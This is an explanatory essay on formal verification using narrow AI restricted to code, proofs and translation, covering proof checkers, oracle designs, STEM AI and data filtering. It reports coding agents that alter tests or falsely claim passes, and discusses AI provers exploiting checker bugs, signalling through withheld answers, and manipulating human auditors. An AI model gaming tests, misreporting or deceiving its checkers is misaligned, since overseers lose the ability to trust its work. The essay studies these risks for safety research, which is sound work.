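# Verifying other systems with AI limited to code, theorem proving and translation

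## What is proposed, and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or hardware design has a stated property. The property is written as a *specification*, which *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes as a formula in a logic fixed beforehand. A *formal proof* derives that formula in steps small enough for a computer to check. Engineers have verified a C compiler, an operating-system kernel and cryptographic code this way. Each project took years of expert labour, or close to it, and Yao (2026) says in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that this labour is why verification remains rare in production software.

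Some AI safety researchers want to verify other systems with an AI that is good at little besides writing code, proving theorems and translating between ordinary and formal language. People would run its proofs through a small checking program and use those that passed to establish facts about other systems, such as that a compression library gives back the data it received or that a controller never leaves its safe range. Omohundro, who has long argued for mathematical proof as a safety tool, lists nearly the same three abilities. He says his own proposals need no new AI capabilities, only further progress in theorem proving, verified software synthesis and autoformalization (translation by AI into a formal language).

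The proposal combines two separate ideas, checking an AI's output and keeping the AI narrow. Checking protects people against false proofs, and it works just as well on the output of a fully general AI. Narrowness protects against other things a capable AI might do that a proof checker can't help with, such as persuading its operators or planning an attack. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* sketches an extreme case, in which a model is trained only to output formal proofs and humans type in all the definitions. Miyazono, in *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, describes narrow systems with quantitative safety guarantees as one use of "guaranteed safe AI", a framework in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that people can verify.

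### Why nobody has to trust the finder

A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100, nearly all of them nonsense. Checking one candidate means reading it once. For Metamath, a deliberately simple proof language, a checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, a figure that Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, lean on heavily. (Strictly, nobody has shown that the search must be hard. If P equalled NP, the great open question of computer science, there would be an efficient way to find any reasonably short proof. Hardly anyone expects this.)

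Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, has an example small enough to follow by hand. Take two variables, *x* and *y*, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No assignment satisfies all four conditions. The proof adds two lines. Line 5 is *x*, with the hint "1, 2". If *x* were false, condition 1 would force *y* to be true, and condition 2 would fail. Line 6 is a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Since *x* is true, condition 3 forces *y* to be true, and condition 4 fails. A checker follows the hints in order and never searches. Two variables have only four assignments, so one could try them all, but 300 variables have about 10^90, and then a proof with hints is very useful if somebody has found one.

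The work therefore divides between an *untrusted prover*, which may be an AI, a person or a lucky guess, and a *proof checker*, which decides whether the proof is valid. A mistaken or hostile prover can waste the checker's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker is correct. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) says a suitable checker is a few thousand lines long and treats everything else, including the AI, as untrusted. He created Lean, one of the main *proof assistants* (software in which people and programs write formal proofs). The checker inside a proof assistant is called the *kernel*.

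Small programs can still have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in Lean, treats a proof as trustworthy "modulo" the kernel, but adds that this caveat is usually unnecessary because so many people have used the kernel so heavily. That seems reasonable for mathematicians who want their theorems to be true, but less so for a prover that might be looking for flaws to exploit. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to pass off a fake proof of any statement, including a false one, as valid.

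### The larger of two numbers

Suppose someone wants a function that takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger. Writing *r* for the result, the specification is

$$a \le r \;\wedge\; b \le r \;\wedge\; (r = a \,\vee\, r = b).$$

The result is at least *a*, it is at least *b*, and it equals one of them. Here is a program in Lean, followed by the specification as a theorem about it, and a proof:

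```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_spec (a b : Int) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The lines after `by` are instructions for building the proof. They replace the name `larger` by its definition, split the problem in two at the `if`, and call `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, on each half. Nobody needs to trust any of these instructions, because what they produce is a longer and more primitive proof, and the kernel checks that. In ordinary notation its content is this:

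| Claim | When *a* ≤ *b*, the program returns *b* | Otherwise, the program returns *a* |
|---|---|---|
| result at least *a* | *a* ≤ *b*, the assumption of this case | *a* ≤ *a*, true of every number |
| result at least *b* | *b* ≤ *b*, true of every number | *b* ≤ *a*, because *a* ≤ *b* is false |
| result equals *a* or *b* | *b* = *b* | *a* = *a* |

For each step, the kernel checks that the cited rule exists, applies to formulas of this shape, and yields the formula written down. It then compares the final formula with the one in the theorem.

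Suppose the prover cheats by submitting a program that always returns *a*. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the claim "result at least *b*" becomes 5 ≤ 3. No sequence of valid steps can prove this, so the kernel rejects any proof submitted with the program.

The kernel would not, however, catch a mistake in the specification itself. If the last condition, that the result equals *a* or *b*, is left out, the function |*a*| + |*b*| satisfies the remaining conditions, even though it returns 8 for 3 and 5. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the function meets this weaker specification, because the proof is valid and the specification is wrong. Miranda (2026) divides the work accordingly in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question."

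### What a proof adds to tests

A test runs the program on chosen inputs. A one-line function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. The six entries in the table above cover every pair.

De Moura also argues that an AI that optimises for passing a fixed set of tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem. He cites a C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks and that, by his account, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Yao likewise reports coding agents that change the tests or claim to have passed tests they failed. Some faults are also almost impossible to detect with tests of this kind. For example, an encryption routine can return the right answer on every input while its running time varies with the bits of the secret key, and an attacker who measures the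 running time can then recover the key. A proof that the running time does not depend on the key rules this out, provided the specification covers running time.

A proof gives certainty only relative to what is usually called the *trusted base*: the specification, the axioms, the checker, and the match between the mathematical model and the real machine. De Moura's claim, "A proof cannot be gamed," is therefore too strong, as |*a*| + |*b*| shows. The match with the machine can also fail. Suppose the program had read "if *a* − *b* < 0 then *b* else *a*". One can prove that this returns the larger number, but the proof is about mathematical integers, which have no size limit. On a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around when they overflow, if *a* is two billion and *b* is minus two billion, the difference comes out negative and the program returns minus two billion as the larger number.

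The best-known recent case at the scale of real software is zlib, a widely used C compression library. An AI agent converted it to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input under 1,024³ bytes. De Moura calls the size limit, which is stated in the theorem, an artefact of how the agent built its proof. The theorem does not require compression to make the data smaller, so it would also hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged.

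### Two families of tools

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) grew out of mathematics. Each has a small kernel and a library of earlier results. Lean's mathematical library had passed two million lines by 2025, by Yao's count. Traditionally, the user supplies the proof, with whatever automation the tool offers, and the kernel checks all of it.

Verifiers such as Dafny, F\* and Verus grew out of programming, and their users mostly don't have to write proofs themselves. The programmer annotates the code with what must hold before, during and after it runs. The tool translates the program and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, often Z3. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, the solver would check, roughly, whether any values of *a* and *b* make the result violate the specification. If the solver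 returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and the tool accepts the program.

This is much quicker to use, but nothing in the standard arrangement checks the solver's reasoning. A solver that finds a violation can show the offending numbers, but when it reports none, as Philipp points out, there is nothing to inspect, and the verdict depends on the solver and the translation into formulas, both of which are large, fast-changing bodies of code. Dozens of bugs in z3 have made it give wrong answers. Philipp therefore makes z3 write a certificate, much like the two extra lines in the four-condition example, and runs it through verified checkers, so that neither the solver nor the AI has to be trusted. In his system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a human reviews only the specifications. This is fairly close to the proposal, except that the AI is not restricted to three skills.

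De Moura objects to solver-backed tools for different reasons. He argues that a bare pass or fail result gives an AI little to learn from, and that proofs that depend on a solver's heuristics tend to break when the solver changes. He has an obvious stake in the comparison, but both points are about how the tools work and don't depend on his being impartial.

### Three things that "translation" can mean

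The proposal's third skill covers three different jobs, and a checker helps with only one of them in full.

*Autoformalization* translates a requirement or theorem from ordinary language into a formal statement. Christian Szegedy, one of its pioneers, presents it as a route to safer AI in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). Because the original is informal, no program can prove that the formal statement matches it, so someone has to read and compare the two. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several possible mismatches: a definition differs from the intended one, an assumption is missing, or the conditions contradict each other, which makes the theorem vacuously true.

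*Transpilation* translates a program from one programming language into another, as with zlib's move from C to Lean. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) observes that, because both languages are formal, the old program serves as a complete specification of the new one, and the prover must show that the two behave alike. But a faithful translation also carries over the old program's bugs. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a 2026 agenda for auditing AI-written code, therefore describes preserving only the safe part of the original's behaviour when code moves from C to Rust or Lean.

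*Informalization*, a term used at the Topos Institute (2026), means translating a formal result back into language that people can read. Formal proofs contain far more detail than a human reader wants, so the translator has to choose what to leave out. De Moura hopes that AI will explain specifications in plain language to people who cannot read them. That would be useful, but a reader who knows a specification only through the AI's paraphrase has to trust the AI, which brings back some of the need for trust that the checker had removed.

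### Where the idea comes from

The division between untrusted prover and trusted checker is older than the current interest in AI. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The recipient, called the *code consumer*, publishes a safety policy that states which operations a program may perform and under what conditions. The *code producer* writes the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. Both sides compute the same formula from the program. If this formula, called the *verification condition*, is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula, and the consumer recomputes it to make sure the attached proof is about this program. After checking the proof once, the consumer can run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

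The method does not rely on signatures or reputation. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to decide which network traffic an application receives. His hand-written machine-code filters, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language that systems then used for safety. A simple version of the proof checker took a couple of pages of code.

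In Necula's scheme, the code producer had to find the proof, which meant finding loop invariants (statements that stay true each time round a loop). He thought it unlikely that proving programs directly would scale to realistic sizes, and looked to compilers that would generate proofs as they worked. The present proposals would have AI find the proofs. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, surveyed mathematical systems as "oracles" that only answer questions. *Relevant limited AI* discusses a related idea, an AI that may output only proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro then made proof-carrying code the centre of a plan for controlling advanced AI. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the everyday version, in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the human keeps a small checker.

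*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* acknowledges several problems that this leaves open. Code can satisfy every specified property and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to specify. A capable AI might attack the checker. Many of the tasks people want AI to do also have nothing to do with code.

Anyone who wants to use the scheme must therefore first decide whether a limited AI would be useful, since one that only proves theorems could be quite safe but help nobody. If it would be useful, its builders must either find a way to keep other skills out or decide that a general model behind a checker would serve as well. Someone then states the property formally, the AI produces a program together with a proof, and the checker examines the proof. The proof rests on assumptions that must be examined separately. The last question is how to handle neural networks, which fit the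 scheme worst because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. The options are to prove what one can about the network directly, or to put verified code around it or in its place.

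## Deciding whether a narrow system is worth building

An AI system's *capability profile* is what it can and cannot do, and how well it does each thing. The developers of a *narrow system* deliberately limit what it can do, here to code, theorem proving and translation. They need a reason to do this, since it takes effort and gives up whatever a broader model could have done. Better proofs can't be the reason, because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs from any source, whatever else that source can do.

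### Where no checker decides

Narrowness can only matter for things that a person judges, or that nobody judges. The outputs of the proposed system differ a lot in this respect:

| Output | What decides whether to accept it | Could knowledge of people help a bad output through? |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | The kernel | No |
| A program with a proof | The kernel, for the specified property; a person or nobody, for everything else | Only for everything else |
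| A formal statement of a requirement | A person who compares it with the original | Yes |
| A plain-language account of a result | A person | Yes |

Some dangers have little to do with whether an output is acceptable. The person asking may want to do harm, in which case a correct answer is worse than a wrong one. A capable system might also affect the world other than through its answers, for instance by exploiting a fault in the computer it runs on. Whether making a system narrow reduces these dangers depends on which abilities it lacks.

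### Knowing little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for more work on AI without human models. They use "human model" to mean any part of a system that predicts or imitates human judgement, such as a component trained to predict which outcomes people will approve of. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

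In their example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. The operators first try it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether to trust the designs depends on what information the system has. If it has information about transport but none about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has information about what people find convincing, the design may look good for that reason alone. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the material.

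Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of designs are good, and the auditors pass 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs, 18 good ones and 8 bad ones pass, so a design that passes is good about 69% of the time. Now suppose the system has learned what impresses the auditors so well that its bad designs pass as often as its good ones. A design that passes is then good only 20% of the time, the same as before the audit.

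Knowledge of psychology wouldn't help a system get an invalid proof past a sound checker, so the argument has almost no force for proofs. It has considerable force for specifications. Someone deciding whether a page of formal logic really means "the controller never leaves its safe range" is in the same position as the transit auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant add that the problem remains even when the system knows nothing about people, because developers who reject suspicious outputs, adjust the system and try again gradually select for outputs that get past them. They expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that has a model of its judges.

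They also worry about bugs. If a programming error flips the sign of the objective, a system that was supposed to solve puzzles will avoid solving puzzles, whereas a system that was supposed to satisfy human preferences will work against them. A system that predicts people accurately also needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. (They mention further risks, such as a simulation of a person detailed enough to suffer, and sub-systems with goals of their own, though they think human models make the latter only slightly more likely.)

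This fits the proposal awkwardly, because one of its three skills is translation from ordinary language, which a system learns from text written by people and often about them. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves find it hard to see how anyone could automate turning a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans.

### Splitting the translator from the prover

One way out is to use more than one system. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from the observation that the ability to learn is separate from what has been learned. An infant can learn any language and doesn't know a word of one. He imagines a time when AI systems can rewrite AI systems, and proposes giving one of them the job of making the smallest possible program that still passes a set of tests of learning ability:

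```
Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL))
    → MDL-distilled-AI
```

The first argument rewrites the second, and MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the shortest description of a thing. The rewriting would remove vocabulary, which takes up a lot of room, contributes nothing to the ability to learn, and can't be reconstructed afterwards, since no one can deduce from logic that the English word for a dog is "dog". It would tend to remove plans too, because a plan for acting in the outside world has to contain facts about it.

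The developers would then make copies of this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one subject, keeping a record of everything it reads. Restarting a copy from a saved state before each task would stop it from accumulating knowledge from task to task. Drexler gives theorem provers as his first example of such specialists.

In his design for an engineering system, one specialist communicates with users in a restricted part of a natural language. Another turns their requirements into a formal description and reports any that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible. The specialists that produce designs receive only the formal description. Under the same arrangement, the present proposal would have a translator with a fair amount of knowledge about people and a prover that needs none. The translator would still be a risk, but people could concentrate their attention on it.

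Drexler acknowledges that a collection of safe parts may well add up to something with very broad abilities, since engineering firms and whole economies consist of specialists. He also acknowledges that planning how to reach a goal comes in degrees, with circuit design near one end, strategy near the other, and no obvious line between them. The scheme fits current technology less well than it did in 2015, when he could write that machine learning already kept learning ability and knowledge apart. Large language models acquire much of their ability to pick up new tasks from the same human text that gives them their knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether developers can keep the knowledge out or remove it later.

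### Questions with one right answer

One approach is to limit what a system knows, and another is to leave it no choice about what to answer. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* argues that an AI can act on its own preferences only where several answers are open to it. So people should ask questions with a single right answer that they can check.

The simplest design is an oracle for theorems. It takes axioms and a statement, and produces a proof, a disproof, or nothing. A checker examines the argument, and people see only "proved", "disproved" or "gave up", never the argument itself. If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a proof and a disproof, so the only possible results for each question are the correct answer and "gave up". A stricter design also hides the checker's exact code, so that the oracle can't tailor a fake proof to a known flaw.

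The post suggests limiting the silences by shutting the system down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. Over 10,000 questions, the system could then withhold 100 answers of its choosing. There are about 2^800 ways to choose them, so the pattern of silences could carry about 800 bits, roughly as much as a hundred typed characters. That seems tolerable, but a prover working on hard problems will fail much more than 1% of the time even if it never withholds a proof, and nobody can tell these failures from deliberate ones. The operators must therefore either ask easy questions or raise the limit, which would let the silences carry more information.

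They also get at most one bit of information per question. In principle, an operator could still extract a whole program this way. The operator first asks whether any 8,192-bit program that meets the specification begins with 0. If the oracle proves that one does, the first bit is 0. If it proves that none does, the first bit is 1 (assuming some program of that length works). The operator then moves on to the second bit. After 8,192 questions, the operator has a one-kilobyte program, and the oracle has had no influence over which one. But proving that no program with a given beginning works is usually far harder than finding one that does, and such a proof may not exist.

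People who want software would rather get the program and its proof together, but that removes most of the protection. A program with 100 names, each picked freely from 1,000 possibilities, can carry about 1,000 bits of information in the names alone. The post gives a worse example, in which someone asks for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it sorts correctly. The program they get sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war, and the proof is still valid because the specification covered only sorting.

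The suggested remedy is to disguise the questions. A computer can translate any search problem whose answers are quick to check into a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and links, and then shuffle the labels at random before passing it to the AI. The AI solves the puzzle without being told what it was about, and the computer reverses the shuffle. The version in the post mistakenly relies on matching two whole graphs. Nobody has shown that every such search problem translates into that one, and most complexity theorists doubt it. Finding a copy of one graph inside a larger one would work instead, and the labels can still be shuffled. A more serious weakness, also raised in the post, is that if the questions contain enough about the real world, such as most of Wikipedia, a sufficiently capable system might recognise the pattern despite the shuffling.

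### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assesses a broader kind of narrow system, which he calls STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect the network's internals to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger asks the same four questions about every proposal. Two concern *alignment*, which is whether an AI pursues what its developers want.

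| Question | His view of STEM AI |
|---|---|
| *Outer alignment*: if the model really pursued its training objective, would people like the result? | Probably not, in the limit of ever better models |
| *Inner alignment*: does training produce a model that pursues that objective? | Unclear, and the sandbox alone doesn't settle it |
| *Training competitiveness*: can a leading team afford this without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard these problems are for machine learning, compared with language or robotics |
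| *Performance competitiveness*: does the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | One of the biggest sticking points |

The pessimism about outer alignment comes from the general argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. The best possible solver of science problems might therefore come into conflict with people, even if it was trained only on science. The inner alignment problem is subtler, because a model that considers nothing outside its sandbox could still create another model that does. According to Hubinger, developers can either try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve goals or limit any such search to the immediate answer. He hopes that either would be easier if the system has no models of humans.

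He is more positive about performance than the table suggests. Solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else people might do with advanced AI. But he thinks STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, can't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about people and alignment is partly about people. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without helping anyone learn how to make AI safe.

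A system limited to code, proofs and translation could not develop the medicines and materials that made STEM AI attractive, but it would also lack the knowledge of chemistry and biology that would make STEM AI dangerous in the wrong hands. Its answers come with proofs, unlike a new drug or alloy. Hubinger's verdict on alignment research also seems a little too harsh for such a system, because the sandbox around an AI and the program that checks its proofs are ordinary software, and one can verify them without any theory of human values. Verifying this software is a small part of the problem, and arguably not the part he had in mind.

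All of these proposals depend on the same assumption. Write *c* for a capability profile, *U*(*c*) for how useful a system with that profile is, and *D*(*c*) for how dangerous. The hope is that some profiles satisfy

$$U(c) \ge u \quad\text{and}\quad D(c) < d,$$

where *u* is enough benefit to justify the effort and *d* is the point where a catastrophe becomes possible. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, plainly belongs in this region, so the region isn't empty if *u* is modest. It may be empty if *u* is "enough to get humanity through the arrival of superhuman AI". There may also be suitable profiles that no training method reaches. And *c* has to describe the whole arrangement, not just the model, since a modest model with internet access and a program that keeps calling it can do things that the model on its own cannot.

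### Which theorem would help?

Drexler lists how to use a superintelligent theorem prover among his open questions, and nobody has given an answer that satisfies the people most worried about AI. An oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof might be entirely safe, but no one has described how knowing which statements follow from the axioms of set theory would let people prevent an AI catastrophe. Telling everyone to build only such oracles wouldn't work either, because humanity has no way to enforce it.

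Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, would like the idea to work. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an April 2022 post by azsantosk, collects what he said about it in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A *pivotal act* is a single achievement that saves the world from destruction by AI. If an AI that only proves theorems could bring one about, Yudkowsky said, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He imagined aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement in number theory. Humanity would then have a plausible way to survive. Without such aliens, anyone who proposes building a theorem prover for this purpose has to name a theorem whose proof would make a pivotal act possible.

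MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced a public question session on these debates, with Yudkowsky, Ngo, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah among those answering. One questioner suggested that researchers might state as a theorem that a method of choosing actions with certain good properties exists, for example that it never creates other goal-seeking processes which then defeat its purpose. A constructive proof would provide the method, and the prover would not need to know anything about the universe or about people.

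The reply was that such a theorem would leave out most of the work. Let *A* be the set of available actions. A method of choosing is a function *f* that takes a description *g*, which gives every action a score, and returns an action. The obvious thing to ask is that *f* always picks an action with the best score:

$$\forall g : A \to \mathbb{R},\;\; \forall a \in A, \quad g(f(g)) \ge g(a).$$

For a finite set of actions, this is easy to satisfy and to prove, because the function can go through the list and return the action with the highest score. Suppose a vehicle can turn left or right, and *g* gives left a 3 and right a 7. The function returns "right", and the theorem guarantees that no action has a higher score. If the bridge on the right has collapsed and the 7 should have been a 0, the theorem is still true even though the function sends the vehicle into the river.

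One can make the theorem harder by requiring *f* to find a good action among astronomically many with limited computing power. Proving this would be a real advance. But somebody still has to supply *g*, which means knowing how the world works, describing it coarsely enough to compute with, working out what each action leads to, and judging how good the result is. Anyone who could do all this has probably solved alignment already and could build the system directly. The replies gave the example of writing a theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate, inventing whatever technology this takes. Nearly all of the difficulty is in stating the further condition that the AI does not destroy the world.

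The questioner fairly replied that today's developers can't reliably build an AI that pursues a goal they choose, even a bad one, and that a theorem might help with that part. An AI that made the strawberries and wrecked the world in the process would still show that somebody had solved half the problem. The exchange ended without a clear answer to this point. The replies claimed only that nobody had proposed a useful theorem and hardly anyone seemed to be looking for one, not that none exists.

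The post by azsantosk is an attempt to look, though it doesn't produce a theorem. It suggests using a mathematical AI to make $100 billion or more in finance, materials or software, then paying for an intelligence agency that finds dangerous AI projects and persuades them to stop. For comparison, it puts the CIA's yearly budget at $15 billion. One commenter observed that these are two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with a lot of money. The AI contributes mainly to the first, and the difficulties of the second are all political.

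### Modest targets

The argument about *g* is strong against theorems of the form "this AI will do good in the world", but much weaker where people already have a precise description of what they care about, as they do in much of computing. The natural reply to the usefulness objection is therefore to aim for something more modest: secure software, firewalls and hardware.

Consider a firewall that protects a database. A reasonable specification says that a packet from outside may reach the database only if it answers a connection that a machine inside opened earlier. That fits on one line of logic and mentions no human values. The packet filters in Necula's work on proof-carrying code were a small version of the same thing. A divider circuit is simpler still. Given a whole number *n* and a positive number *d*, it must return *q* and *r* such that

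$$n = qd + r \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le r < d.$$

There are far too many inputs to test, and a fault in the circuit affects every program that divides.

The proofs protect against one large class of failures. The verified firewall has no programming errors that let forbidden packets through, but it can't stop an employee from following a link in a fraudulent email and opening a connection to the attacker from inside. The verified divider never returns a wrong quotient unless the factory makes a faulty chip, but it could still leak information through the time it takes. These gains are a reason to verify a lot of software, but they are not a plan for surviving superintelligence. Much of the disagreement arises because some people are thinking about improving software and others about surviving superintelligence. Someone who thinks that only a pivotal act counts would see no value in even a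 thousand verified firewalls.

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* predicts that a powerful solver of checkable problems would greatly help people build AI systems with provable properties, even if not all of alignment reduces to such problems. A commenter asked which parts of alignment do. The clearest candidates are the containers and checkers that any AI would run inside.

The reply has a second limitation, which its supporters tend to overlook. Modest targets are a good reason to want AI theorem proving, but not a reason to make the prover narrow, because a general model whose proofs are verified by a checker would serve just as well. Justifying a narrow prover requires identifying a danger that the missing abilities would have created. The best candidates are misleading translations and explanations and, in systems much stronger than those needed to verify a divider,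 manipulation and planning.

### Oversight, performance and generality

Some researchers accept that modelling humans is dangerous but still want AI to do it, because it makes supervision possible. If people inspect and correct an AI's reasoning, it will learn something about what they look for. If developers keep it ignorant of people, they lose a tool that might have caught a badly reasoning system early. These researchers see little chance of a good outcome with hardly any human modelling. They favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but regard this as mostly separate from technical safety work. Garrabrant replies that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks, that both deserve effort, and that far fewer people work on manipulation.

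For theorem proving, there is a better answer. Kumar and Garrabrant note that some methods of supervising AI might carry over to systems without human models if a purely algorithmic judge replaced human feedback. A proof checker is such a judge. Developers can train a prover using only the checker's results, so that it learns to produce proofs the checker accepts, which is what they want. The checker tests the proof but not the reasoning that led to it, so a prover could in theory produce valid proofs for bad reasons. This approach also doesn't help with translation from ordinary language, which people have to judge.

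Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that human models may make systems better at many tasks, including tasks unrelated to people. One can measure whether that holds for proofs and code by comparing specialised provers with general models.

A very strong theorem prover might not be able to stay narrow. Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians use the same mental abilities their ancestors used to make stone axes and deal with other people. Proving a hard theorem involves setting intermediate goals and working towards them, much as other ambitious projects do. If machines do mathematics in a similar way, a system with superhuman mathematical ability might need little else to become superhuman at strategy.

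The evidence from humans is weaker than it looks, however. Humans didn't evolve to prove theorems, so human mathematicians had to rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. A machine trained on proofs from the start doesn't have this history. Yudkowsky himself thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that a system could reach superhuman level in formal proof by combining a huge stock of shallow patterns with a deep search, much as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, without coming to pursue goals in the world. Much probably depends on the kind of mathematics. This approach seems capable of searching for proofs with existing concepts, but inventing the concepts that open up a new field seems much closer to general intelligence.

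Knowledge of human life is harder to keep out of a model that writes code than out of one that proves theorems. Software handles payrolls, medical records and dating profiles, and collections of real code are full of comments, names and arguments between developers. Even a model trained only on such code learns a good deal about how people live. One could train only on verified code with the comments removed, but there isn't much of it.

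### If others build general systems anyway

Even a narrow system that works perfectly may not prevent what its supporters fear, because other developers can still build broader ones. *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* concedes that its own design can't solve the problem during a race, because it would be much less efficient than ordinary AI. Hubinger suggests that a narrow system could still help during a race if it gave its owners such a large advantage that they could invest heavily in making later systems safe. Nanotechnology might provide that advantage, but it's hard to see how verified firewalls would.

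Some supporters hope that a profitable narrow system would weaken the case for general AI, since people could have most of the benefits without the risk, but so far there is no evidence of this. The leading companies sell general models, and customers seem to like having one system that does everything.

A weaker version of the reply is easier to defend. Verified software remains useful even if somebody else has built a dangerous AI. If anything, it becomes more useful, since an AI that breaks into computers needs flaws to exploit, and a verified component has fewer of them. Verification helps even if only some organisations adopt it, though each is protected only in the parts it has verified. This is also a reason to start soon with whatever prover is available, and it gives no particular reason to wait for a narrow one.

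### Skill with code is also skill at attack

The proposed profile leaves out persuasion, biology and politics but keeps programming, which is where the skills for breaking into computers come from. Removing the other three subjects does little to reduce those skills.

Searching for a proof that a program is secure is nearly the same task as searching for a way to break into it. For example, a program might receive a message, read a number *n* from it, check that *n* is at most 64, and then copy *n* bytes into a space that holds 64. The safety theorem is that, for every *n*, the program copies at most 64 bytes. But if the check treats *n* as a number that can be negative, and the copying step treats the same 32 bits as a number that can't, then −1 passes the check and the copying step reads it as 4,294,967,295. The theorem is then false, and a good prover will report −1 as a counterexample,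 which a programmer can use to fix the bug and an attacker can use to start building an exploit.

A checker doesn't help here, because the counterexample is correct. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* counts this among the attractions of a mathematical AI. It proposes an attack on widely used cryptography as the first and most obvious application for its intelligence agency, and suggests that careful formal definitions would let the AI produce *zero-day exploits*, attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers. AI systems have already found real vulnerabilities in widely used software.

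Defenders do have an advantage, because they can repair the program and then prove that no value of *n* causes trouble. This permanently rules out that kind of attack, so an attacker has to find another flaw. But it only protects people who install the repair, and many devices never receive one. Meanwhile, attackers and defenders can both use the same system with the same three skills, so whoever runs it has to control who may ask about which software, just as they would with a general model.

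The system could also use these skills to attack the computer it runs on or the program that checks its proofs. A commenter on *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* objected that an AI's hardware is part of the world its outputs can affect, and that the AI might learn to trick the proof checker. An expert in logic and programming is better placed than almost anyone to find a flaw like the one fixed in Lean's kernel in July 2026. Keeping the system ignorant of people wouldn't make this harder, but keeping it ignorant of processors, operating systems and the checker's source code would. A prover for pure mathematics could work without knowing about any of these, unlike one that has to verify an operating system.

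## Restricting what a model knows and what it can output

The earliest way to restrict a model is to choose its training text. Language models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, a long first phase in which a neural network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. A network has little chance to learn a subject that is missing from that text. The main experiments so far remove one subject and keep the rest, but a narrow prover needs most subjects removed and only a few kept.

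### Leaving one subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter first searches each document for suspicious terms such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small neural network checks the rest and discards those about dangerous topics. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. A cruder version discards every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

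The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology they scored no better than chance when the researchers had them rate each possible answer on its own. (Showing all the answers together gives too much away. In the original test, always picking the longest of the four scores 46%.)

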